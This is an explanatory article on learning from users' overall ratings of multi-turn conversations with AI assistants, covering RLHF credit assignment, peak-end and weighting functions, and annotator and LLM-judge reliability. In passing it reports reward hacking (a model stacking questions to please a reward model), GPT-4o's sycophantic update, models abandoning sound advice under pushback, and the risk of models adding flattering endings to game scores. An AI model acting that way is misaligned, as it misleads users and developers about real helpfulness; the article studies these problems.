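# Learning what a user wants from their overall judgement of a conversation with an AI assistant

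## The problem of one late score for many replies

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further on people's judgements of its answers so that it writes more of what people rate highly. This later stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form, a person judges one reply at a time. But much of what people do with assistants takes several replies, and they often decide how helpful the assistant was only when the conversation is over. A developer who wants to train on that opinion has one late judgement covering all the assistant's replies.

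Suppose a nurse is applying for a job training hospital staff and asks an assistant for help with the cover letter. The assistant asks which part of her experience the letter should lead with. She answers that she has trained new colleagues on her ward for years, and the assistant writes a fair draft with the right content but a rather stiff style. In the third turn (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), she asks it to take out the bit about night shifts. The assistant deletes the whole paragraph that mentions them, including the account of how she trained her colleagues. In the fourth turn, she points this out, and the assistant puts the account back and removes only the sentence she meant. In the fifth, she asks for a one-page version and gets a letter she can send. She then rates the conversation 7 out of 10.

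That 7 is her final judgement of the whole conversation, which included a useful question, a middling draft, a mistake, a repair and a finished letter. The score doesn't distinguish one reply from another.

Conversations of this shape are common. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude's website and found friction, meaning any event that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, or about a fifth of all conversations, an underspecified request and a misreading by the model compounded each other. Users tried to repair the misunderstanding directly in roughly half of the conversations with friction. These shares are approximate because a language model did the labelling. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, so one rating would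 often have to cover more than five replies.

### Training on single replies

Standard RLHF begins with comparisons. An annotator reads a conversation up to the user's latest message, sees two candidate replies and picks the better one. Developers usually collect this choice only for the last message, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the earlier turns serve as context. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that predicts such choices. It gives each reply $y$ to a history $h$ a number $\hat r(h,y)$, on the assumption that the difference between two numbers determines how likely an annotator is to prefer one reply to the other:

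$$P(y \succ y' \mid h) = \sigma\big(\hat r(h,y) - \hat r(h,y')\big)$$

Here the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. In the last step, the assistant trains against these numbers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

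Lambert notes that in this set-up an episode is one prompt and one reply, and the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. If the nurse's conversation were in the training data, developers would commonly split it into separate prompts, one per turn. The model would reply to the prompt from turn 1, and the reward model would score that reply. The prompt from turn 2 would contain the recorded history, in which the nurse has already explained what the letter should lead with, whether or not the model just asked her. Training therefore neither rewards a good question for the better draft it makes possible nor penalizes a bad guess for the problems it causes later. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes an even simpler variant, in which developers train only on the last reply and treat everything before it as fixed. Single-reply training was still in use in October 2026, when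 *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used it as the starting point for its experiments.

An annotator could in principle prefer the question after imagining how the conversation would continue, but this is hard to do. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater cannot tell whether asking was better than answering without seeing the user's reply and how the assistant uses it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators who see only the earlier context favour complete but presumptuous answers. They tested a remedy in which simulated users answered each clarifying question, the model replied again, and the preference went to whichever first reply led to the answer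 the user expected. Compared with the usual labels, this raised the overlap between the models' answers and the expected ones by 4 to 5% for three small models. The task was answering short factual questions, which is very different from writing a cover letter.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) test the time horizon more cleanly in *CollabLLM*. They trained several versions of a small model on document writing, all with the same reward for task success, brevity and interactivity. One version computed the reward on the immediate reply, and the others computed it after simulating one to three further turns. The versions that looked ahead did better on all three measures. In one coding example, a judge of immediate helpfulness scored a reply that guessed at the user's unstated requirements above one that asked about them, while the forward-looking reward gave a higher score to the reply that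 asked.

Later models behave the same way. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when they simply receive it. On the ambiguous programming requests in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), models that reason at length before answering were not much better at asking for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (November 2026) still describes models that fill the gaps in open-ended requests with assumptions. None of these findings isolates RLHF as the cause, but they are what one would expect from training that does not account for what happens after the reply.

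Single-reply training can lead a model to ask too many questions as well as too few, because the reward for a question does not depend on what the user's answer leads to. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the model learned to stack several questions in one reply because the reward model scored that pattern well.

### The conversation as a decision process

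To give a question credit for its results, we have to treat the whole conversation as one episode. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The notation here follows the paper's, with small changes.

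| Symbol | Meaning | In the cover-letter conversation |
|---|---|---|
| $x_k$ | the user's message in turn $k$ | $x_3$: the request to cut the bit about night shifts |
| $y_k$ | the assistant's reply in turn $k$ | $y_1$: the question about what to lead with |
| $h_k$ | the history: all messages and replies up to and including $x_k$ | what the assistant has to go on when it writes $y_k$ |
| $g$ | the user's goal, hidden from the assistant | the letter the nurse wants, including wishes she has not voiced |
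| $\pi(y_k \mid h_k)$ | the policy: the assistant as a rule for choosing replies | the model in training |
| $K$ | the number of turns | 5 |
| $\tau$ | the whole conversation, $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_K, y_K)$ | all five turns |
| $R(\tau)$ | the outcome score, one number between 0 and 1 | 0.7 |
| $r_k$ | a turn reward: a number for reply $y_k$ alone | none; the nurse gave only the 7 |

After each reply, the user writes the next message with probability $P_U(x_{k+1} \mid h_k, y_k, g)$. Single-reply training leaves this term out. The nurse wrote the fourth message only because of the mistake in the third reply. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models the same feedback but, to keep the mathematics manageable, assumes for its main results that a user's message depends only on the reply just before it. This is a strong simplification, because a person may return in turn 5 to something from turn 2.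 The user's messages also carry evidence about how the conversation is going. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) observes that the next message may supply information, approve, reject or correct. Training on the outcome alone leaves those reactions unused.

The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected outcome score, $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. Wang and colleagues apply no discount for time, so a reply in turn 1 that raises the final score by a tenth is worth as much as one in turn 5 that does. For any single reply, the quantity of interest is

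$$Q(h_k, y_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) \mid h_k, y_k\big],$$

the outcome score to expect once the assistant has sent $y_k$ and the conversation runs on from there. Single-reply RLHF in effect sets $r_k = \hat r(h_k, y_k)$ and maximises each $r_k$ separately. A high total of such rewards need not mean a high $R(\tau)$, as Wu and colleagues point out with the example of an article whose introduction and conclusion are each fine and do not fit together.

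A small calculation shows what the difference amounts to for the nurse's first turn. Say the assistant could skip the question and guess what the letter should lead with, and would guess right with probability $p$. A wrong guess lowers the final score by $L$. Asking costs her a little patience, $c$, and her answer settles the matter. Asking is then the better reply when

$$(1-p)\,L > c.$$

With invented values of $p = 0.5$, $L = 0.3$ and $c = 0.05$, the expected loss from guessing is 0.15, well above $c$, so the question is worth asking. If her first message had made the choice nearly certain, with $p = 0.95$, the loss would be 0.015 and the assistant should just write. An annotator who reads only the first reply sees $c$, because a question looks unfinished next to a full draft, but has to imagine $L$. The condition also explains why a general instruction to ask more is a poor substitute.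 When Wu and colleagues told a model to be proactive, it sometimes asked when there was no need. On a separate test, training raised the share of ambiguous cases in which their model asked from 16% to 53%, but lowered the share of clear questions it answered directly from 90% to 72%.

$Q$ is hard to estimate in practice because, according to Wang and colleagues, people with the same goal write very different messages and the only score comes at the end of the conversation. A developer therefore needs to average the scores of many conversations to learn much about any one reply.

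### Four properties and two delays

The final judgement is holistic, aggregated, delayed and personal. These properties are easy to run together, and each makes a different kind of trouble.

*Holistic* means that the user judges the conversation as a whole, including things no single reply can show, such as whether the assistant recovered from a mistake. A reply that looks bad on its own can look good as part of the whole conversation. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller whose high opening price seems like a mistake until it turns out to be part of a strategy for getting a better deal.

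*Aggregated* means that one number stands for many replies. An aggregated score need not be holistic. In the multi-turn experiment of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the reward for a conversation is the mean of the scores for its replies, and nobody judges the conversation as a whole. A written review from the nurse would be holistic but not aggregated, since she could say that the third reply annoyed her. A developer cannot tell from her 7 whether she forgave the mistake or took off two points for it. How people weigh the turns against each other is a question for psychology.

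The judgement is *personal* because another applicant might have given the same five turns a 9, or a 4. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) accounts for this when scoring single replies by giving each user their own thresholds on a five-point scale, between 3 and 4 for a satisfactory reply and between 4 and 5 for an excellent one. Users differ in taste as well as strictness. In Wu and colleagues' study with human participants, one person praised the untrained model for doing exactly what they asked, and another complained that it agreed with pretty much everything. Where the user needs to be specified, $R_u(\tau)$ stands for the score from user $u$.

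*Delayed* covers two separate waits, one for the score and one for the consequences. The nurse gives her rating at the end of the conversation, four turns after the question that helped to earn it. Other replies and her own messages come in between, which makes it hard to tell which reply deserves the credit. She does not yet know whether the hospital will invite her to an interview, and may not find out for weeks. This second wait is worse in one respect, because the score itself may turn out to be mistaken, and only a hindsight rating, given after the user has learned what followed, could correct it.

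OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the small group who tried the model before release seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the error to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of the assistant changes over time. The episode doesn't test whole-conversation ratings, because the thumbs rated single responses and were one of several changes. But it shows that people can sincerely approve of something that serves them badly, and users can make the same mistake when they rate a whole conversation before seeing the results.

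### The conversation and the letter

The nurse's 7 also doesn't measure the letter's quality. She might have given a 4 to a conversation that produced an excellent letter after an hour of exasperating corrections, or a high score to a pleasant one that produced a poor letter. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) separates three questions that a single rating tends to blur: whether the process or the output is being judged, whether the user or an outsider is judging, and whether the judgement concerns quality or liking. A recruiter's opinion of the letter is an outsider's judgement of the output's quality, while the nurse's score is a user's judgement of the process and output together, and partly reflects how much she liked them. Research often groups all of this under "human preference", according to *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities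 of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025).

A user's satisfaction can have little to do with the quality of the finished product. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) examined 184 sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on travel plans, data tables or literature summaries. A language model scored each finished product against a rubric, and that score had almost no correlation with the user's satisfaction (+0.03). Among products of similar quality, people were less satisfied the more they had to read and write (−0.24), and that effort differed about seventyfold between travel plans in the same top quality band. In a separate charting task with 42 sessions, participants' confidence in the result rose with effort (+0.41), so even the wording of the question to the user can change whether a long conversation raises or lowers the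 score.

The figure of +0.03 probably understates the link. The automatic scores agreed imperfectly with human scorers (a correlation of 0.68 on a sample of these sessions), and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The sessions also all ended in a finished product, which leaves out the failures that would presumably have displeased people most. Even so, these problems seem unlikely to hide a strong relationship so completely. When Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an assistant and rate the document and the interaction separately, their trained model got higher ratings on both and saved about a tenth of the time. But the same person gave both ratings, so the results are weak evidence of what an outside reader would have thought of the documents.

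$R(\tau)$ could stand for any of these things, and training experiments often use something other than a user's opinion. Wu and colleagues combined the match to a reference answer with a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. Wang and colleagues used the similarity of the finished document to a target text, the correctness of a mathematical answer, and a language model's score for medical advice. Language models played the users in both sets of training runs, and no person's final judgement went into the reward.

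## How people combine turns into an overall judgement

A final judgement such as the nurse's 7 depends somehow on what she thought of each turn. To find out how, researchers ask people to rate the turns as well as the whole conversation, and then look for a function that gets from the first set of ratings to the second. Write $s_k$ for the user's own satisfaction with turn $k$, as distinct from the turn reward $r_k$, which a developer assigns for training. The problem is to find a function $f$ for which

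$$R(\tau) \approx f(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_K),$$

with both sides on the same scale. The answer matters for training because different functions can turn the same five turns into a good conversation or a poor one.

### Candidate functions

The simplest candidate is the mean, in which every turn counts equally. More generally, the final judgement could be a weighted average,

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

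Psychologists call it a recency effect when later turns get more weight, and a primacy effect when earlier turns do. With linear weights, turn $k$ of five gets weight $k/15$ under recency and $(6-k)/15$ under primacy. All these functions are additive, a form that much of learning theory also assumes. Alternatively, the judgement might depend on only the worst turn, only the last turn, or, under the peak-end rule, the average of the most intense moment and the final one.

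Suppose the nurse gives 5 to the opening question, 4 to the draft, 1 to the turn in which the assistant deleted her paragraph, 3 to the repair and 4 to the finished letter.

| Function | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 4) / 5 | 3.4 |
| Linear recency weights | (1×5 + 2×4 + 3×1 + 4×3 + 5×4) / 15 | 3.2 |
| Linear primacy weights | (5×5 + 4×4 + 3×1 + 2×3 + 1×4) / 15 | 3.6 |
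| Worst turn | lowest of the five | 1 |
| Last turn | rating of turn 5 | 4 |
| Worst and last turn | (1 + 4) / 2 | 2.5 |

The bottom row follows the peak-end rule if the mistake was the most intense moment. In studies of pain, the peak is always the worst moment because pain is only ever bad. Conversations also have good turns, and one of those can be the peak. On a scale where 3 is neutral, the nurse's 5 for the opening question is as far from neutral as her 1 for the mistake. If the question was the peak, the rule gives 4.5.

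All six functions give a score of 3 to a dull conversation in which the user rated every turn 3. The nurse's conversation scores higher than this under the mean, but lower under the average of the worst and last turns. A developer who trains on such comparisons would make the assistant's five replies to the nurse more likely if they used the first function and less likely if they used the second.

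The choice of function also affects which turns seem to need work. If the mistake in turn 3 had been less serious and the turn had scored 3, the mean would be 0.4 higher and the average of the worst and last turns would be a full point higher, but the last-turn score would not change. Raising the finished letter's score from 4 to 5 adds a full point to the last-turn score, a third of a point under recency weights and less than a tenth under primacy weights.

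We can't tell from the nurse's actual score which function the nurse follows. Half of 7 is 3.5, which lies between the mean and the primacy figure, but a strict rater who follows one function can easily give the same score as a generous rater who follows another.

### Peaks, endings and duration

The peak-end rule comes from research on pain and other feelings that change from moment to moment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about a degree, which still hurt but usually hurt less. The order of the two trials varied. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. 22 of the 32 chose the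 longer one, although it added 30 seconds of pain to the 60 in the shorter one.

Of the 21 students whose discomfort dropped by at least two points on the experimenters' scale, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer. But their choice correlated strongly with their memory of the overall discomfort (0.80) and only weakly with their judgement of which trial was longer (0.16), a pattern psychologists call duration neglect.

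Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged another person's discomfort from a series of ratings, one for every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though the longer series adds five minutes of discomfort. Under the peak-end rule, the score drops from 8 to 6. The plain mean also drops, from 5 to 4.75, so preferences like this one are consistent with averaging the discomfort but not with adding it up. The size of the difference fits the peak-end rule better, and an equal mix of peak and end explained 94% of the variation in people's judgements there.

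The same logic applies to a conversation. If the nurse's assistant had added a sixth turn with friendly interview tips, and she had given it a 5, the mean would rise from 3.4 to about 3.7 and the average of the worst and last turns from 2.5 to 3, even though the letter would be no better. An assistant trained on final scores could learn to add such endings, whichever of these two functions people use.

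Other experiments found the same pattern with milder experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 people short and long versions of pleasant and unpleasant film clips. The strongest and final feelings during a clip predicted the overall evaluation well, and the clip's length added nothing to the prediction. Kahneman and colleagues also summarise a study by Redelmeier and Kahneman of colonoscopy patients, who rated their discomfort every minute during the procedure, then judged the whole of it straight afterwards and again a month later. Discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted these judgements with substantial accuracy. The length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, made no significant difference.

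*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes from this literature. The peak-end score correlated with people's overall evaluation at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). It predicted the evaluation better than the first episode or the general trend did, and duration had almost no effect. The peak-end rule is therefore a decent summary of how people remember experiences, but the plain mean of all the episodes did about as well, so the pooled evidence gives no reason to prefer the rule to an average.

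It's also unclear how far this applies to work with an assistant. The nurse's fourth turn undoes most of the damage from the third, whereas nothing later in a cold-water trial repairs what came before. Duration also seems to matter more. Imai and colleagues found that, for products of similar quality, people were less satisfied the more they had to read and write, which is hard to reconcile with duration neglect. Kahneman and colleagues expected exceptions. They suspected that first moments dominate some memories, and noted that the pleasure of hoping for a good outcome may count for nothing if the episode ends in disappointment. This might apply to nine pleasant turns that never produce a usable letter.

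### Weights in conversations

Studies that directly measured people's judgements of conversations have produced conflicting results. Two found that later turns count for more. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with one of four small chatbots until each side had written six messages. They marked after every reply whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they rated the bot from 1 to 5 on similar questions, giving about 68 final ratings per bot. When the researchers regressed the final score on the six turn ratings, later turns generally had larger coefficients, which the researchers interpreted as a possible recency bias.

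This pattern could have other causes. The conversations opened with greetings, and it is hard to judge a bot's quality from its answer to "Hi!" The workers also gave the sixth rating just before the final one, with the whole conversation in mind, so the sixth rating may already reflect their overall opinion.

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five crowdworkers read each conversation and rated three hand-picked replies for relevance and interest. They then gave their overall impression on a new page, without being able to go back. When the other person accepted a film suggested in the final turn, that turn affected the overall impression more than the earlier turns did. In about a tenth of their comments, the workers mentioned success at the end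 as a reason for their score.

Of the replies the workers rated irrelevant, 43% came from conversations they found satisfactory overall, so they don't seem to have judged a conversation by its worst turn. The purpose of the conversation is to find a film, so the last suggestion may matter because it is the one the user accepts, rather than because it comes last.

Siro and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much of the overall judgement can't be predicted from the turns, however they are combined. The two turn ratings explained 58% of the variation in overall impressions, while four ratings of the whole conversation, such as whether the recommender had understood the request, explained 83%. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because the workers rated only three turns of each conversation and gave the four broader ratings together with the overall one. But one would also expect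 a gap if people judge the conversation as a whole.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) instead suggests that early turns matter most. Over 45 days, 51 people brought their own questions to a search assistant, played by other people who looked up the answers. This produced 1,131 conversations, with about three assistant turns in each. After a conversation, the user rated every turn from 0 to 4 and then the conversation as a whole. The researchers tried weighting the turn ratings in ways that could rise, fall or bend in the middle, and they predicted the overall rating best when the early turns weighed most.

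These weights helped only slightly. Chu and colleagues gave each function two conversations from the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and checked whether it scored the satisfactory one higher. The mean of the user's own turn ratings got 86.6% of the pairs right, and weighting the turns by position raised this to 87.8%. The preference for early turns appears to come from an analysis of turn ratings from outside annotators, who often disagreed with the users. The researchers also point out that someone who has just rated every turn is likely to consult those ratings when judging the whole conversation, which makes any kind of average look more accurate than it otherwise would.

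We should expect only small gains when the candidates are all weighted averages, because their results are so similar. If the ratings of five turns vary equally and independently, a score with linear recency weights has a correlation of 0.90 with the plain mean. If the ratings of any two turns have a correlation of 0.5, which seems plausible when the same assistant is serving the same user, the score's correlation with the mean rises to 0.98. Such functions are hard to distinguish with only a few hundred conversations. An assistant would still learn different things from them, since linear primacy weights make the first of five turns five times as important as the last, and recency weights do the reverse.

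Bad turns might also count for more wherever they occur. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), a team at Amazon, first assumed that they don't. They asked ten people to complete tasks with a voice assistant and rate each session. A model that predicted whether the user was satisfied was right for 68% of the sessions, and for 79% when it was also given the plain mean of each session's estimated turn ratings.

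A year later the team dropped the assumption, reasoning that a user may be dissatisfied even when most turns succeed. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on users' final ratings and let it learn how much each turn should count. It gave more weight to unsatisfactory turns, but the difference is slight in the paper's example, a conversation of 12 turns. Equal weights would be 0.083 each, and the learned weights range from 0.073 to 0.090. Applied to the network's own estimates of the turn ratings, the learned weights lower the average only from 2.65 to 2.54. The network also receives a separate summary of the whole conversation, so the weights may be weak evidence of how people judge.

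Chu and colleagues instead found that highly rated turns counted for more, and suspected that this was because the outside annotators' low ratings were less reliable. Individual users also differ in how they judge a conversation overall. In an illustrative conversation from Bodigutla and colleagues, the assistant fails to book a table at either of two restaurants. The network predicts a rating of 2.3, but the user, whom they describe as generous, gives a 4.

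### Why the studies disagree

Conversation length might explain why Smith's study found recency and Chu's found primacy, since people are more likely to forget the beginning after six exchanges than after three. Research on search engines makes this explanation less convincing. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (Chen, Dou and Mao, 2024) reviews a similar dispute over how to score search sessions with several queries. Older measures give later queries less weight. User studies then suggested that later queries should weigh more, and measures built on that idea had the strongest correlations with people's satisfaction. In a dataset from the researchers who proposed those measures, sessions average only 3.4 queries, so short sessions can evidently show recency too.

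The task seems a better explanation. A person with a factual question wants the answer in the first reply, and the later turns often deal with side issues. A person looking for a film, or the nurse with her letter, gets what they came for near the end. If people give most weight to the turns that matter most to their goal, a study will find primacy or recency depending on where those turns tend to fall.

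In a search conversation the first answers also influence whether there are any later ones. Chu and colleagues model this by assuming that a user continues only while they still have patience and don't yet have what they need. If $p_t$ is the probability of the first after turn $t$ and $q_t$ the probability that the user already has enough, the conversation continues with probability

$$p_t\,(1 - q_t).$$

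The model predicts the final judgement from these two quantities. It got 70.1% of the pairs right using the outside annotators' turn ratings, compared with 64.6% for a simple unweighted score, but it brought no significant improvement when using the users' own turn ratings. Unsatisfactory conversations were also shorter, averaging 2.6 assistant turns compared with 3.2 for satisfactory ones. A very bad first answer can therefore end the conversation and make up most of what the user judges.

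The timing of the ratings may also matter. Smith's crowdworkers rated each reply as it arrived, while Chu's users rated the turns only after the conversation. According to a theory by Hogarth and Einhorn, people who judge a short, simple series step by step give later items more weight (recency), because each new item adjusts their current opinion, while people who judge it once at the end give earlier items more weight (primacy). *Number averaging behavior* (1970) reports primacy in people who saw a series of numbers and guessed the average only at the end.

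In a more recent experiment, reported in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado isolated the effect of step-by-step judgement. They gave 159 people the evidence in a criminal case, four items from the prosecution and four from the defence. Some judged the probability of guilt after every item. Their final estimate averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Others judged only after seeing all of each side's evidence, and the order made no significant difference to their estimates. In a second study, people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's all at once, and again the order had no significant effect.

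If conversations work the same way, asking for a rating after every reply may create some of the recency that the researchers find, and users who only give a final score may show less of it. But this doesn't explain everything, because Siro's crowdworkers also rated the replies after reading the conversation and still gave the final suggestion the most weight. In a repeat of the cold-water experiment without ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so a better ending can improve a memory even when people don't rate the experience as it happens.

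Small changes in how and when users are asked for the final judgement could shift the weights further. In research on well-being, Back (2025) found that the effects of peaks and endings depended on whether the question about the past was global or more specific, and on whether a "peak" or an "end" meant a moment, a day or a week. The nurse might weigh the turns differently when asked how the conversation went than when asked how useful the assistant was. Delay probably matters too, since Smith and colleagues cite older experiments in which the latest information had more influence when people gave their judgement at once, while it was still fresh. A user asked for a rating the next day might therefore give the last turn less weight than a user asked as soon as the conversation ends.

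### Evidence from current assistants

None of the conversation studies above involved anything like a current assistant. The largest bot Smith and colleagues tested had 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. In Chu's and Siro's conversations, people played the assistant, and the Amazon team studied requests to a voice assistant. Judging by Shao and colleagues' averages, conversations are also often longer now, so there is more to forget and more time to repair a mistake. People who spend ten turns improving one document can also look at the document when they give their score, so they may not need to remember the turns.

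More recent work on conversations with language models often measures something other than the user's final judgement. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) examines real programming conversations, but a language model assigned the satisfaction scores. Human reviewers, who relied partly on thanks or complaints in the user's next message, agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. This may be a reasonable way to find bad replies, but it can't show how users weigh them, because the users never rated the conversation as a whole.

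*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* does use feedback from the original users, but for single turns. It argues for this choice on the grounds that a score for the whole conversation can dilute the few key turns that determine whether the user is satisfied. This is also a hypothesis about $f$, and it is plausible given how much one accepted suggestion mattered in the film conversations. If it's right, a turn's position is mostly a proxy for its importance, and weights estimated on one kind of task will not transfer to another.

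The cleanest test would be an experiment with current assistants in which the same mistake is randomly placed early or late in the conversation and users give only a final score. Random placement would separate the effect of a turn's position from that of its importance, and leaving out turn ratings would avoid the risk that rating turns changes the overall judgement. Varying whether the assistant then repairs the mistake would also show how much a good recovery makes up for it. The functions in the table can represent that effect only by giving the repair a high rating of its own.

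## How the judgement is collected or estimated

A developer can ask for the nurse's opinion of the conversation. But asking can be disruptive, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, and some users will ignore the question. Developers and researchers therefore often get the outcome score from other sources, and the main ones record different things.

| Source of the score | What it would record about the cover letter | What it would miss |
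|---|---|---|
| The user's own rating | the nurse's 7 | which replies earned it |
| A comparison of two whole conversations | which one is better | how good either of them is |
| A test of the finished product | whether the letter fits on one page and covers her training experience | the deleted paragraph and the trouble of getting it back |
| An outside annotator | a stranger's opinion of the transcript | wishes she never voiced |
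| An LLM judge | a model's score for the transcript | the same wishes |
| A simulated user | a model's behaviour or rating when it plays the nurse | how she would really have behaved |
| Reactions in the conversation | her complaint in turn 4 | whatever she thought but didn't type |

### Ratings and comparisons

The user's own rating is the most direct of these, but it is noisy. When Smith and colleagues collected final ratings of their four small chatbots, the scores depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so they had to run all four at the same time to make the scores comparable. A developer who compares this month's average rating with last month's could easily mistake a change in the raters for a change in the assistant.

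Comparisons avoid some of this noise, since a strict rater and a generous one can agree on which of two conversations is better. Smith and colleagues compared their largest bot with a version of it that wrote shorter replies. People who saw two conversations side by side preferred the bot with longer replies 77% of the time. When the researchers instead drew pairs of final ratings from separate conversations, the same bot came out ahead only 58% of the time.

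The people making these comparisons were reading other people's conversations. To compare two of her own, the nurse would have to write the letter twice, and the second time she would already know what it should lead with. So comparisons will usually have to come from an outsider or a language model.

### Tests of the finished product

A test of the product is easy to repeat, and flattery can't influence it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what such tests miss. In it, 20 language models helped simulated users with 806 tasks in six areas, including programming, financial advice and travel planning. Each simulated user followed a private card describing a person's needs and habits. A language model then judged whether the assistant had met the needs that the user actually expressed.

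In 4,594 of these programming conversations, the program passed its tests and the conversation was also scored on how well the assistant met the user's needs. The assistant left at least one stated need partly or wholly unmet in 43.8% of them. The share was 22% for a professional who wanted detailed, typed code and 67% for a user who wanted plain language. In one case, the program was correct, but the assistant wrongly explained the step the user was trying to understand.

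A test can penalize an assistant for doing what the user wants. The travel test gives credit only when the assistant records a choice. One assistant met both of the user's stated needs but postponed the choice, and got no credit. Another recorded a rental car that the user had asked to keep provisional, and got full credit.

A test can catch mistakes that a satisfied user would overlook. In one financial case, a client objected to a recommendation without offering new facts. Of the 17 models that had started with the answer favoured by the expert scoring scheme, 16 withdrew it. In the conversation that Deng and colleagues describe in detail, the assistant met all three of the client's stated needs, but its score for the advice fell from 64.8 to 53.4. The researchers acknowledge that other recommendations could have been reasonable, but the client had given no reason to abandon this one.

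### Outside annotators

An outside annotator can judge how a conversation went as well as what it produced. Chu and colleagues studied conversations in which people played the search assistant. They asked annotators in groups of three to read each conversation, imagine themselves as the user and rate it from 0 to 4. The median of their initial ratings exactly matched the user's for 33% of whole conversations and 39% of turns. When the researchers merged the top two grades, "satisfactory" and "highly satisfactory", these figures rose to 62% and 68%, so much of the disagreement was over which of those two grades to give.

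The 33% appears to describe a difficult subset, probably the conversations that the researchers sent back to the annotators for revision. Elsewhere, they report that the annotators' shared rating matched the user's in 62% of conversations where all three annotators agreed and in 48% of those where only two did. These two groups make up more than 85% of the conversations, so the overall rate of exact agreement should be above 40%.

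Annotators who agree with each other are thus more likely to agree with the user, at least when they rate independently. Agreement reached through discussion is a much weaker sign that they agree with the user. After two rounds of revision and a meeting, the three annotators agreed almost perfectly on whole conversations, but their exact agreement with the users had risen only from 33% to 35%. They were also no better at identifying which of two conversations the same user had preferred (71% both before and after).

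Talking it over may not have helped because an annotator reading the transcript doesn't have to wait for an answer or do anything with it. The largest gaps were in 33 conversations where the user and the annotators differed by at least two grades, and the user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. Users most often complained that the answers were too short to be useful, but some found them too long, and two were annoyed by slow replies.

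### LLM judges

Language models are much cheaper than annotators, but recent tests of their judgements are discouraging. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who afterwards answered survey questions about how well the conversation went. Four models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, some from the transcript and some from the audio. The highest correlation between a model's ranking and the participants' was 0.32.

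The models could distinguish very good conversations from very bad ones. When each pair matched one of the 91 most successful conversations with one of the 35 least successful, the best judge was right for about 94% of pairs, while choosing the longer transcript was right for 83%. On a more ordinary set of pairs, no judge reached 70%, and choosing the longer transcript was right for 61%. A developer mostly needs to make the harder kind of comparison, because two versions of the same assistant rarely differ as much as the best and worst conversations in a large collection.

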